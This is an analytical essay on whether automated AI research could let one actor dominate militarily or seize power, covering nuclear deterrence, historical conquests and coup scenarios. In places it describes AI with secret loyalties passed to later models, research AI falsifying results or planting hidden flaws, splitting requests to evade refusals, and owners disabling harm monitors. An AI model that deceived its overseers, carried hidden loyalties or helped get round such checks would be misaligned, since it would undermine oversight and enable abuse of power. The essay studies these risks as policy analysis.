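The first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, has been under construction since 2020 and is due in 2031, according to *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). Even modest changes to existing warheads typically take ten years. Smaller equipment can also be slow to develop. The US Army has tried three times over eight years to give its soldiers augmented-reality headsets for close combat, and GAO found in June 2026 that none of these attempts had yet delivered an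 operational capability.

Automated research would shorten these times, but cutting a 12-year programme in half would still leave six years. A government in a hurry could also avoid many of the budget disputes and changes of mind that lengthen peacetime programmes. The Manhattan Project produced and tested an atomic bomb in about three years, from 1942 to 1945. But even three years is much longer than the four to fourteen months by which Chinese AI models have recently trailed American ones.

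Fast research can also make weapons outdated before they are finished, because a shipyard has to settle on a design before it cuts steel. If research delivers ten years of progress per calendar year, a submarine that takes eleven years to build will be 110 years behind the laboratories when it enters service. If the leader keeps waiting for a better design instead, it will have no submarine. It would probably do better with cheap weapons that it could replace often.

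It could also change the software in weapons it already has. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, notes that an autonomous American Reaper drone would look the same from outside as the remotely piloted one, because only the software would differ. Commanders would still want the upgraded drone tested.

### Why armed forces gain unequally from the same technology

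Horowitz, a political scientist, explains the unequal gains by how much money and organisational change a force needs to adopt an innovation. The financial cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The organisational change is hard if the innovation alters what a force sees as its main job or threatens the officers with the highest status.

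Horowitz's main example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but it was the world's best navy at fighting with battleships, and it initially used the aircraft mostly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships. They realised that a carrier could be a floating airfield that attacked on its own, and this changed naval warfare. Even once this was known, carrier warfare was hard to copy, because launching and recovering aircraft at sea and coordinating them with other ships is very difficult. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master it and failed, and when Horowitz wrote, China was only starting to become competent after two decades of work.

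A navy can therefore invent a weapon and benefit less from it than others do. Similarly, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move and concentrate its forces quickly.

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, applied the same idea to AI when Pruet and colleagues interviewed him for their OpenAI paper. He said that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process". He compared an army that cannot absorb AI to someone sitting in front of a feast with his jaw wired shut.

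Automated research can help develop doctrine, since an AI system could simulate a new kind of battle thousands of times to find out how best to use a new weapon. But it could not make officers accept the answer. Daniels and Chang recall that the US Air Force preferred crewed bombers to intercontinental missiles until President Eisenhower put direct pressure on it. Many European armies failed to copy Napoleon's mass mobilization even after he had beaten them repeatedly, because arming so many ordinary people threatened the hierarchy. Medium-sized powers may adopt innovations faster than large ones in periods of rapid change, so the controller's rivals might make better use of its inventions than it does.

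Civilian demand also affects how long an advantage lasts. According to Horowitz, no army could keep a lead in railways for long, because merchants everywhere wanted them too, whereas a weapon with no civilian use, such as a stealth aircraft, spreads much more slowly.

When a weapon spreads, its effect may change. The machine gun helped attackers when only they had it. Once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the stalemate of the First World War.

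### Undersea sensing and other possible surprises

Rapid research could also make existing weapons obsolete. Designers of the Columbia-class submarines have to guess what sensors the last of them will face near the end of their service, around 2080. If research sped up tenfold, as Pruet and colleagues imagine, undersea sensing in 2040 would be at the level otherwise expected in 2130, fifty years beyond what the designers planned for. The last of the twelve submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment.

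Generous and colleagues say defence planning depends on two clocks, one for building weapons and one for the science that determines what an enemy can do. They expect AI to put the two out of step. Building is the slower process, but that applies to sensors as well as submarines. If a physicist discovers a better detector, somebody must still make many of them and put them in the sea, in orbit or on aircraft before they can find submarines.

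Pruet and colleagues list several kinds of advance that might disrupt deterrence, which vary greatly in how much construction they require. Coatings that absorb radar or infrared would make aircraft and ships harder to detect, but crews would have to apply them to a fleet. Better batteries would let drones operate for longer, but factories would have to make them. Quantum sensors might detect submarines by how the vessels disturb magnetic fields. High-temperature superconductors could do the same because they are extremely sensitive to the disturbance a metal hull causes, and a material that works at higher temperatures would be easier to use in the field.

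An algorithm that breaks an enemy's encryption is useful as soon as it runs, provided that the leader has already intercepted the messages. Generous and colleagues estimate that six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, might in the best case produce one promising idea a year for attacking a cipher, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. They estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Failed attempts would therefore cost little, but all thousand might fail, because the cipher may have no practical weakness.

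A mathematical discovery is also easier to hide than a factory. Pruet and colleagues note that Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, which now underlies secure communication online, and kept it secret for years before others described it publicly. A leader that could secretly read its rival's naval orders might learn where the rival's submarines were going without inventing a better sensor.

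### What a disarming strike requires

Nuclear deterrence is the hardest test of the fourth premise, because a state that can still destroy its attacker's cities does not need to win the war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI will probably not take this protection away. When they explained their reasoning to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in March 2026, Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most. He put the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over North Korea at a thousandfold, and said it gave them similarly little leverage.

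Lalwani said an attacker could undo a secure second strike by destroying the weapons before launch, disabling the networks that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles in flight. An attacker has a disarming advantage if some combination of these reduces the expected retaliation to a level it is willing to bear.

Let N be the number of warheads, d the share that the attacker destroys or disables before launch, and i the share of the rest that it intercepts. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others', then

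average number that arrive = N(1 − d)(1 − i)

chance that at least one arrives = 1 − [1 − (1 − d)(1 − i)]^N

Say the victim has 300 warheads. If the attacker destroys 95% of them, 15 are left, and if it intercepts 95% of those, an average of 0.75 arrive. The chance that at least one gets through is about 53%.

| Warheads | Destroyed before launch | Rest intercepted | Average number that arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
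|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90% | 90% | 3 | 95% |
| 300 | 95% | 95% | 0.75 | 53% |
| 300 | 99% | 99% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 300 | 99% | 0% | 3 | 95% |
| 1,500 | 95% | 95% | 3.75 | 98% |
| 1,500 | 99% | 99% | 0.15 | 14% |

Destroying 95% of an enemy's 300 warheads and intercepting 95% of the rest would be an extraordinary military achievement, but the attacker would probably still suffer a nuclear explosion. If both rates were 99%, the risk would fall to about 3%. Without interceptors, the attacker would have to destroy 99.997% of the warheads to keep the risk to 1%, which in practice means finding every one.

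Interceptors take the longest to build, so a leader that relied on the inventions it could build fastest, such as software for finding targets, would need that software to be almost perfect.

The formula treats each warhead as if it were in a separate place, but many are carried together. Winter-Levy said that one submarine could carry as many as 200. Missing one submarine could therefore leave the victim with most of an arsenal of 300. An attacker would also have to hit submarines, silos and mobile launchers within minutes of each other, before the victim could fire whatever was left.

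Experts disagree about whether an attacker must be able to eliminate a rival's entire nuclear arsenal. In the classic theory of mutually assured destruction, which most academics favour, destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. The damage-limitation school, which has long influenced American policy, holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If a rival believes that the attacker can limit its losses, the attacker's threats to escalate become more credible. The leader in automated research could therefore gain some power to coerce a rival well before it could safely disarm one, but it would be betting on how the rival's government judged its willingness to lose two cities.

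### How AI might end the secure second strike

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike has been physically possible but too expensive. He lists six requirements: the attacker must stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, its mobile launchers and its silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, and a country with a large AI lead could work on all six requirements at once.

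Pimpale proposes using satellites to find the submarines. Some moving submarines leave a faint wake that radar can detect from orbit, and lasers of the right frequency can reach submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines that the satellites had found. The radar satellites could also look for the trucks on which Russia and China move some of their missiles. Tens of thousands of interceptors, already in orbit, would shoot down any missiles that escaped the attack. More accurate warheads could have much smaller explosions and little fallout, which might reduce the deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands. Pimpale thinks governments have been willing to start wars that killed that many people.

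Some of this is under way without automated research. The United States plans to launch its first satellite for such a radar constellation in 2028, and its Golden Dome project includes interceptors in space.

His argument about costs is especially relevant to a controller without general AI, because it does not depend on robots. He uses the accounts of the American rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28% to 48% of their budgets on research and development and another 21% to 22% on administration and sales. Most of this is desk work. Research and testing can also make parts expensive. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing, may contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components but sell for more than $100,000, because its few buyers have to cover that work.

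But these accounts do not support Pimpale's tenfold saving. If research and administration became free, a rocket would still cost 31% to 51% as much as before. For a tenfold saving, the cost of making and launching rockets would also have to fall by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale expects part of that fall, because production includes engineering, and parts would get cheaper too. The other production and launch costs are materials, welding, assembly and launch crews.

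Even a tenfold cost saving might not be enough for dominance. Pimpale compares the cost of adding a missile with the other side's cost of stopping it. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so a tenfold saving on interceptors would only make the two costs equal. The defence gains a clear advantage when he supposes that an interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold saving. At equal costs, a leader could win only by outspending its rival, which it could do if it were several times richer.

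A less expensive route would use AI to analyse information that governments already have. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Countries such as China parade their missile launchers in public, so an AI system could learn to recognise them from the many pictures available. Even if the system only narrowed the area in which a launcher might be hiding, an attacker could destroy the whole area with fewer warheads. AI might also combine sonar, magnetic readings and radar images to track submarines, or help hackers delay the order to retaliate.

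A better way of analysing old data is the most worrying possibility for a rival, because the rival may get no warning. Outsiders could not see the change, whereas they could see a new constellation of satellites or thousands of interceptors for years before they were ready. Better analysis is also the kind of invention that automated research could deliver soonest.

### How a rival could protect its missiles

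A rival would take countermeasures while the leader worked out how to disarm it, and many of these are simple. Lalwani mentioned putting nets over roads, using decoy vehicles, and moving launchers at night or under cloud. Launchers can also drive faster, which enlarges the area an attacker has to search. None of these measures requires AI as good as the leader's, so a technological gap of several years, or even decades, might matter much less here than in a contest between fighter aircraft.

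The sea offers even more protection. Water blocks radar and distorts sounds that travel far, and growing commercial traffic adds background noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. A navy can also create false targets by playing submarine recordings through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines usually stay near home, where their own side can interfere with foreign sensors. Winter-Levy cited work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least twenty years.

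Missile defence has roughly half an hour to stop hundreds of missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. Decoys often cost less than the interceptors fired at them. AI may learn to tell decoys from warheads, but it will learn partly from a rival's missile tests, which the rival can design to mislead it.

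Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and a state could also smuggle a bomb into a port. Suppose the leader is 99% effective both at destroying missiles and at intercepting them, but its rival also has ten nuclear torpedoes and the leader has only a 50% chance of stopping each one. On average five would arrive, and the chance of stopping all ten would be less than one in a thousand.

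Generous and colleagues recommend this kind of variety to the United States itself. They doubt that modifying existing systems can protect against every weakness AI might find, and prefer to prepare many different means of retaliation that do not all fail for the same reason. The United States has already developed some such means that it chose not to deploy. Generous and colleagues warn that this approach could start a dangerous arms race.

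Attacks on communications have similar limits, because cutting off the order to fire may delay a second strike without preventing it. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground and might survive a direct hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation automatically if its leadership had been killed.

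Winter-Levy thinks what matters most is whether rivals adapt faster than AI progress turns into a military advantage. Rivals have sometimes adapted slowly. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike, but those years would have been extremely dangerous if the United States had also known the position of every Soviet missile on land.

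The countermeasures carry risks of their own. Fast-moving launchers have more accidents. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may let lower-ranking officers decide to launch. Pimpale expects states to react in such ways long before a disarming strike is possible, because they think one may become possible. Deterrence might then survive, but with a higher chance of accidental nuclear war.

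### Trusting a strike that nobody can rehearse

Lalwani gave 80,000 Hours the example of a president who is told that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to launch hundreds or perhaps thousands of warheads based on that claim, with no way to test it first.

To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 successes in a row. They could fire interceptors at dummy missiles, though with decoys made by their own side, and compare predicted submarine positions with sightings near ports. But they could not test malware by attacking an enemy's real command network, because that would look like the start of a war. They could test it on a model of the network, but the model would contain only what their spies had learned.

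A mistake that affects every warhead at once can also invalidate a calculation that treats their risks as independent. Suppose engineers promise to destroy 99% of a rival's 300 warheads before launch and 99% of the rest in flight, which leaves a 3% chance that any arrive. Suppose there is also a one-in-twenty chance that the rival has fooled the whole tracking system, so that all 300 are launched. In that case, three would get through on average. Including this possibility raises the overall risk that any arrive to about 8%. Most of that risk comes from possible deception, which no amount of engineering data could rule out.

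Deception may get easier as well. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts the view of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think that superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike, with that of RAND's Edward Geist, who thinks that AI may be better at hiding things than at finding them and calls it a "fog of war machine". If Geist is right, a rival whose AI is years behind the leader's could still create enough doubt to deter an attack, because creating doubt is much easier than removing it.

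Similar predictions have been wrong before, or at least early. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that two leading scholars warned in 2006 that mutually assured destruction was ending, and were still arguing this 17 years later. Sensors and missiles have improved since, so the scholars may have been right about the trend. But no government has acted on it, and leaders whose own cities would be at risk probably want far more certainty than a scholar does.

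### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. It also had by far the largest economy, and its cities were undamaged. If a single invention could ever give a country control of the world, the atomic bomb should have done so then.

The four-year American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not bring dominance over the Soviet Union. During that time the Soviets tightened their control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the Americans responded to the blockade with an airlift. One reason the monopoly did not bring dominance was that the United States had very few bombs, 9 in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, according to figures its government later declassified. The Soviet army could also threaten to overrun Western Europe. Winter-Levy adds that American leaders did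 not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and did not want to start another war.

The monopoly also ended sooner than many Americans had expected, partly because of espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a near copy of it.

The case is evidence against the third premise, since even an invention backed by an enormous wartime programme took years to become a large arsenal. It is weaker evidence about the fourth, because a more ruthless government might have made bombs faster and used them, and nobody knows whether that would have led to world domination or a long war in a ruined Europe. Unlike the Soviet Union in 1946, the rivals of a modern leader have been able to retaliate with nuclear weapons for decades.

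### Conquests with small technological leads

The best historical evidence on the other side comes from conquests in which the winner was tiny and only slightly ahead. Kokotajlo's *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three from the early sixteenth century: the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and the Incas, and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque's campaign to control trade in the Indian Ocean by seizing its most important ports. Afonso usually had about a thousand soldiers and was often heavily outnumbered. Portugal was small and poor compared with its opponents, and Europe had no obvious overall technological advantage over India, China or the Middle East. Yet by 1513 he had largely carried out his plan.

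Such cases count against the assumption that a conqueror must start with more power than everyone else combined. But they do not isolate the effect of technology. Local allies may have made up 98% of Cortés's army. Before Pizarro arrived, smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir, which led to a civil war. Critics of Kokotajlo think disease was the main reason for both Spanish victories. They point out that Europeans took until the late nineteenth century to conquer most of Africa, where disease worked against them.

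Kokotajlo replied that the Spaniards would have been hopelessly outnumbered even if disease had killed 90% of their opponents, and that Afonso had no help from disease. The first argument relies on the assumption that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps 10% of its power, but it may keep much less, because people no longer know who is in command and the harvest isn't brought in. The second is stronger, although Afonso took ports, not the great states behind them. The cases suggest that a modest lead can be enough against an enemy that is already collapsing, but they give much less reason to expect it to be enough against a functioning state.

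The African case also shows that the most useful invention may not be a weapon. European armies had better guns than most African armies for a long time, but they couldn't get large forces far inland until they had steamships and quinine, which protected soldiers against malaria. Automated research might remove the one obstacle holding an army back, but whoever controlled the research would need to know what that obstacle was and already have the army.

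Technology has done even less to help foreign powers rule people who will not cooperate. As Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, the United States had unquestioned technological superiority over its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but lost both wars after a couple of decades of trying to impose its will.

A controller that only wanted to stop other countries from developing better weapons could bomb their laboratories instead of occupying their territory. That might work against a state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso also benefited from attacking people who could not strike back at Seville or Lisbon.

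## How this route differs from one that runs on general agents

Someone who controlled automated research would have to find people to fight and govern for them, as Cortés did. Someone who controlled general agents might not, because the agents could also do those jobs.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could use general AI to seize power in a country, including an established democracy. The paper assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, administration, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. If AI can do only the research, many of the paper's scenarios fail because people would still have to do the rest of the work.

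### Who does each job

| Job | With general agents | With automated research only |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | AI systems | AI systems |
| Production | AI systems and robots | Workers, with better machines |
| Fighting | Robots and drones under AI command | Soldiers, with better weapons |
| Policing | AI surveillance and robots | Police officers, with better sensors and software |
| Administration | AI officials | Human officials |
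| Strategy | AI planners, which can also carry out the plan | Leaders and their staffs, with AI analysis |
| Persuasion | AI systems that talk to millions of people at once | Politicians and campaigners, with AI studies of what works |
| AI pursuing goals of its own | It could act through every job it holds | It could act mainly through false results and flawed designs |

AI could supply the same number of researchers on either route. Davidson and colleagues estimate that if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, one company could run the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers by 2030. The world has about 20 million full-time researchers. General agents would still have some advantage in research, because they could also bargain with other firms for data and materials.

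If AI did only the research, people would still run the factories, and relying on their labor would limit economic growth. They could also strike. General AI might make strikes and civil disobedience useless by letting a ruler replace the strikers, but automated research would not.

Soldiers would still do the fighting, and they could refuse an order however good their weapons were. Police might get cameras that recognised every face in a crowd, but they would still have to make arrests and guard prisoners.

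Governments often have legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. Davidson and colleagues warn that cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers in full, for example by enforcing minor laws only against opponents. With automated research alone, the leader would still be short of inspectors, prosecutors and clerks. The government would also still get most of its tax revenue from people's work, so it would have a financial reason to keep them prosperous. Davidson and colleagues fear that a government that got its revenue from AI companies instead would lose that reason, as some oil-rich governments have.

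The two routes differ less in strategy and persuasion. Leaders and campaigners would still make the decisions and give the speeches, but a research system could compare thousands of plans, and one built on a general language model could also give political advice. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes one path in which an elected leader uses AI to win elections, find legal loopholes and gradually remove the checks on his power. This path needs little more than very good advice, so a controller whose research AI also gave excellent political advice could follow part of it without any robots.

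On this route, an AI that pursued its own goals would also have fewer ways to act. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that a rogue AI that still needed human labour could influence leaders, pay people to do things or hack infrastructure. An AI good only at chemistry would do these things badly. It could still falsify a result or hide a flaw in a design, and engineers might not find the flaw before building the design.

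### What remains of the three coup risks

Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make coups more likely: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

Even a dictator today needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse to help. In 1973 the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate, though a third official then dismissed him. A leader with general AI could replace such people with systems that obeyed him. Even robots bought for another purpose could help him stage a coup. In one scenario, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry as tensions with a rival rise. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when they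 conflict.

Automated research would replace scientists and engineers, but not the soldiers and officials whose refusal can stop a coup. Whoever controlled it would no longer have to worry that researchers might refuse, resign or leak, but scientists have seldom been much of an obstacle. Joseph Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. The controller would therefore benefit mainly from better secrecy.

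An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. A company's chief executive might order the AI systems that develop new models to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. That generation would pass it on to later ones, until armies and ministries were using AI that secretly obeyed him. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025, when this would have been very hard to do unnoticed because it took a lot of technical work and the deception was easy to discover. They expect both difficulties to shrink as AI takes over AI research.

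Without AI soldiers or officials, a secret loyalty could exist only in the research systems or in what they design. A research system might keep its best results for one person and perform badly for everyone else, or put a hidden weakness into the control software of a new weapon. The weakness might let a plotter switch the weapon off, which could be enough to keep units loyal to the government from intervening, but it would not make the weapon fight for him.

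Exclusive access is the risk that carries over most fully to this route. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer companies to be able to afford the most advanced AI as costs rise, and governments may merge the remaining projects for security. Within a project, only a few people may have access to the most dangerous capabilities. In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model, giving it to selected organisations so they could strengthen their defences against hacking. Automation would further reduce the number of people with access, though chief executives and heads of state could still demand it.

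The advantage of exclusive access might grow quickly. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of AI progress in the first four months after AI research became fully automatic, a ninefold speed-up. If the next company was four months behind, the technological gap would be about 2.7 years.

But a weapon design still has to be manufactured. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes four ways to seize power with military AI. A leader could give orders to robots that obey him, use robots that are secretly loyal to him, hack the army's robots, or secretly build a robot force of his own. The first three work only if the army already relies on autonomous systems, and the fourth requires AI that can manufacture weapons as well as design them. Automated research alone is not enough for any of the four, so a plotter who had nothing more would have to attempt a conventional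 coup with better equipment.

### A coup with new weapons and human troops

Suppose a president has lost an election and orders the army to close parliament. Automated research has given him software that can cut off military communications and small drones that can disable armoured vehicles. He still needs technicians to run the software, crews to fly the drones, officers to lead troops into parliament, and commanders elsewhere to keep their units in barracks. The next morning he needs broadcasters to announce the new government and officials to follow its instructions.

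The new weapons would reduce the number of people he needed, which might matter more than their firepower. If each person who knows the plan keeps it secret with probability q, the chance that all n of them do is qⁿ. With q at 95%, a plot known to 150 people has less than a 0.1% chance of staying secret, while one known to ten has about a 60% chance. The calculation assumes that people choose independently, and real plotters often tell their troops nothing until the last moment. Still, it shows why a weapon that let ten people do the work of 150 would be dangerous even though it would still need those ten.

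Coups have succeeded with very few troops. Davidson and colleagues mention 150 soldiers who overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s (French troops restored him within days), 60 who overthrew the president of Dahomey, and ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These small groups won because larger forces did not intervene. Soldiers may stay in barracks because they are confused, want to avoid bloodshed, or think the coup has already succeeded. A plotter could use new hacking tools to send every commander a false message that all the others had joined, which might work better than using a new missile.

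Soldiers in established democracies rarely attempt coups, partly because each expects the others to remain loyal. Better weapons would not change that expectation unless a plotter could also deceive the army, and a single commander who could still contact others might expose the deception.

Someone who seizes a capital still needs people to obey him. In March 1920 a brigade of several thousand men occupied Berlin on behalf of the politician Wolfgang Kapp, and most army commanders refused to defend the elected government. But senior civil servants would not work for Kapp, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days. Better weapons would hardly have helped him, since his troops already held the city. General agents that could run the ministries, the bank and the power stations might have kept him in power.

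This need for human cooperation is the main difference between the two routes, but it restrains a coup much more than a foreign war. Soldiers who would refuse to fire on their own parliament will usually fight a foreign army if their government orders them to. A state that used automated research to attack a rival might find all the people it needed through its normal chain of command.

### Machines that replace soldiers and police

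Automated research could weaken this restraint by inventing machines that do particular jobs. A drone could guard a building without being able to do other work. Surveillance could also require far fewer people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Software that read every message and tracked every face could replace most of the informers.

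People would still build the drones and cameras, but they might not know what the government planned to do with them. A worker who assembles a drone for national defence has no reason to refuse, and by the time the government uses it against a crowd, the worker's cooperation is no longer needed. A soldier, however, has to decide whether to take part as the crime happens. Replacing a few thousand soldiers with narrow machines could therefore remove the people whose refusal matters most, even if millions of others still had jobs.

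This objection is serious for a government that can order such machines openly, but weaker for a private plotter, who would have to hide the factory. The machines would also have to work together with little human help. A drone can destroy a vehicle or kill a person, but it cannot search a ministry, judge whether a surrendering colonel is sincere or persuade engineers to restore the electricity. A ruler content to govern by terror would need fewer of these abilities, but would still need food, electricity and money. As he automated more of these jobs, his collection of narrow machines would come closer to general AI.

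### If the research produces general AI

A controller could also use its automated research to develop general AI. If it succeeded, it could follow the route in *AI-Enabled Coups*, and the difference between the two routes would only have given everyone else more time. This objection applies mainly to AI companies and to states that control such companies, because research confined to materials or medicines would not produce general AI.

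General AI in a data centre could take over office work quickly, but replacing soldiers and manual workers would require robots. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1, but say these robots still need significant technical progress to match people. Human workers would have to build at least the first large batch, and human soldiers would still guard the country in the meantime.

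The prospect of general AI also gives a power-seeking controller a reason to wait. If it used its new weapons at once, it would have to rely on people who might refuse, and it would alert potential opponents. It could instead keep the weapons secret, sell some harmless inventions to pay for computing, and wait until general agents could replace some of the people it needed. Automated research may therefore be more dangerous as a step towards general agents than as a separate way to seize power.

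### Research tools that do not refuse

Obedient research tools might serve a would-be dictator better than general agents would. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. A general agent trained this way might consider the whole plan and refuse, but a narrow tool might receive only a request for a lighter motor or a faster way to steer a hundred drones, which would give it no basis for refusing.

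A controller could also hide the purpose from a more capable system by dividing the project into pieces that each look innocent. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a single conversation may not reveal misuse. For instance, finding a flaw in a computer system is the first step in both repairing and attacking it. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which have little or no training to refuse requests, so the developers' leaders may not need to hide anything.

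The obedient tool is probably better for designing the weapons, but it cannot occupy the ministry on the day of the coup. A general agent that might refuse to do so could still be more useful to the controller, especially if he could test in private what it would agree to.

### What a non-agentic Scientist AI would change

Bengio and colleagues propose an AI designed to understand the world without acting in it. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts, one that generates theories to explain data and one that uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It has no goals and keeps no memory from one question to the next.

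For research, it would assign probabilities to rival theories and suggest experiments likely to tell them apart. If two theories were equally likely, for example, it could suggest an experiment for which they predict opposite results, since the outcome would show which one to reject. People would run or simulate the experiment, add the result to the data, and ask for another suggestion. If this works, much of the research process does not require an agent.

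A non-agentic AI may still be general. Bengio and colleagues want to keep general intelligence but remove the goals and the ability to act, and such a system could answer questions about politics and war as well as science. They think narrower versions may be enough for most individual sciences, which would be closer to automated research without general AI.

The system's designers intended it mainly to prevent people from losing control of AI, and they say that preventing misuse would take further measures. Somebody could ask it how to build a dangerous weapon, follow its advice, report what happened and ask for the next step. Repeating this would turn the system into an agent, even if he read each answer and gave the orders himself. Reliable probabilities would be as useful to him as to an honest scientist. He could use them, for example, to estimate which colonels were likely to join a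 coup.

Bengio and colleagues propose having a second copy of the system estimate the probability that an answer or action will cause harm, and block it if the probability is too high. This could stop an ordinary customer from misusing the system. But somebody has to define harm and decide how much risk to allow, and an owner who has the model's files can change the limit or run the system without the second copy. Bengio and colleagues therefore also call for security measures and laws. Their proposal would give other people much less protection from the owner than it would give the owner from his AI.

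They also hope that Scientist AI could help people work out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and how. They say such an agent might be necessary to defend against a rogue AI, including one that hostile people had made from a non-agentic system. An owner of Scientist AI with other motives could use it for the same research.

### A company and a state

A company that controlled automated research would have a great deal of knowledge, but no army and few factories. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, an AI company replaces all its employees with AI, then builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the robots make a drone army. A company with only automated research would have to hire people for every step after the design, and both those workers and the suppliers of explosives would notice that it was making weapons.

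Davidson and colleagues think that building a secret army would be riskier than first dominating industry, even for a company with general AI. A company without it could do more with software than with a secret army, because software needs no factory. It might steal secrets, disrupt an army's communications or blackmail officials, but it could not govern the country afterwards. Its best chance of real power would probably be an alliance with people who already commanded troops.

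A head of state usually lacks the best AI, but he already has an army, a police force, tax revenue and legal authority over factories. He could use a fast procurement programme with little oversight to equip a personal guard, and his soldiers would initially assume that his orders were lawful.

The Genesis Mission, the main American programme for AI-driven science, illustrates this dependence. President Trump launched it in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. It brings together the department's 17 national laboratories, about 40,000 scientists, engineers and other specialists, and partners in industry and universities (Jamison, *The Genesis Mission*, 2026). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), the programme aims to have AI carry out the whole scientific method, from background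 research to analysing results, but needs the biggest technology companies' large AI computers to do it quickly. Its partners include Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Its director, Darío Gil, spoke in February 2026 of speeding up research a hundredfold. The official goal is more modest. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that Gil wants to double, within a decade, the productivity and impact of the $1 trillion the United States spends on research and development each year. If that doubled the pace of invention, for a speed-up factor of 2, a half-year head start would produce a gap of only half a year.

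By October 2026 the Genesis Mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). They include a simulated copy of a fusion machine, chips that can withstand radiation, and AI that designs and runs particle accelerators. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. Congress had not passed the mission's funding for 2027, and both chambers had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Gil said a lack of money was limiting the programme. Many datasets and instruments also needed more work before AI could use them well.

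Genesis had not yet fully automated research. MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* describes researchers who used Google's AlphaEvolve to improve programs for a supercomputer. Some of this work took days instead of months or years, but people still had to set the goals carefully, test the code and review it before using it.

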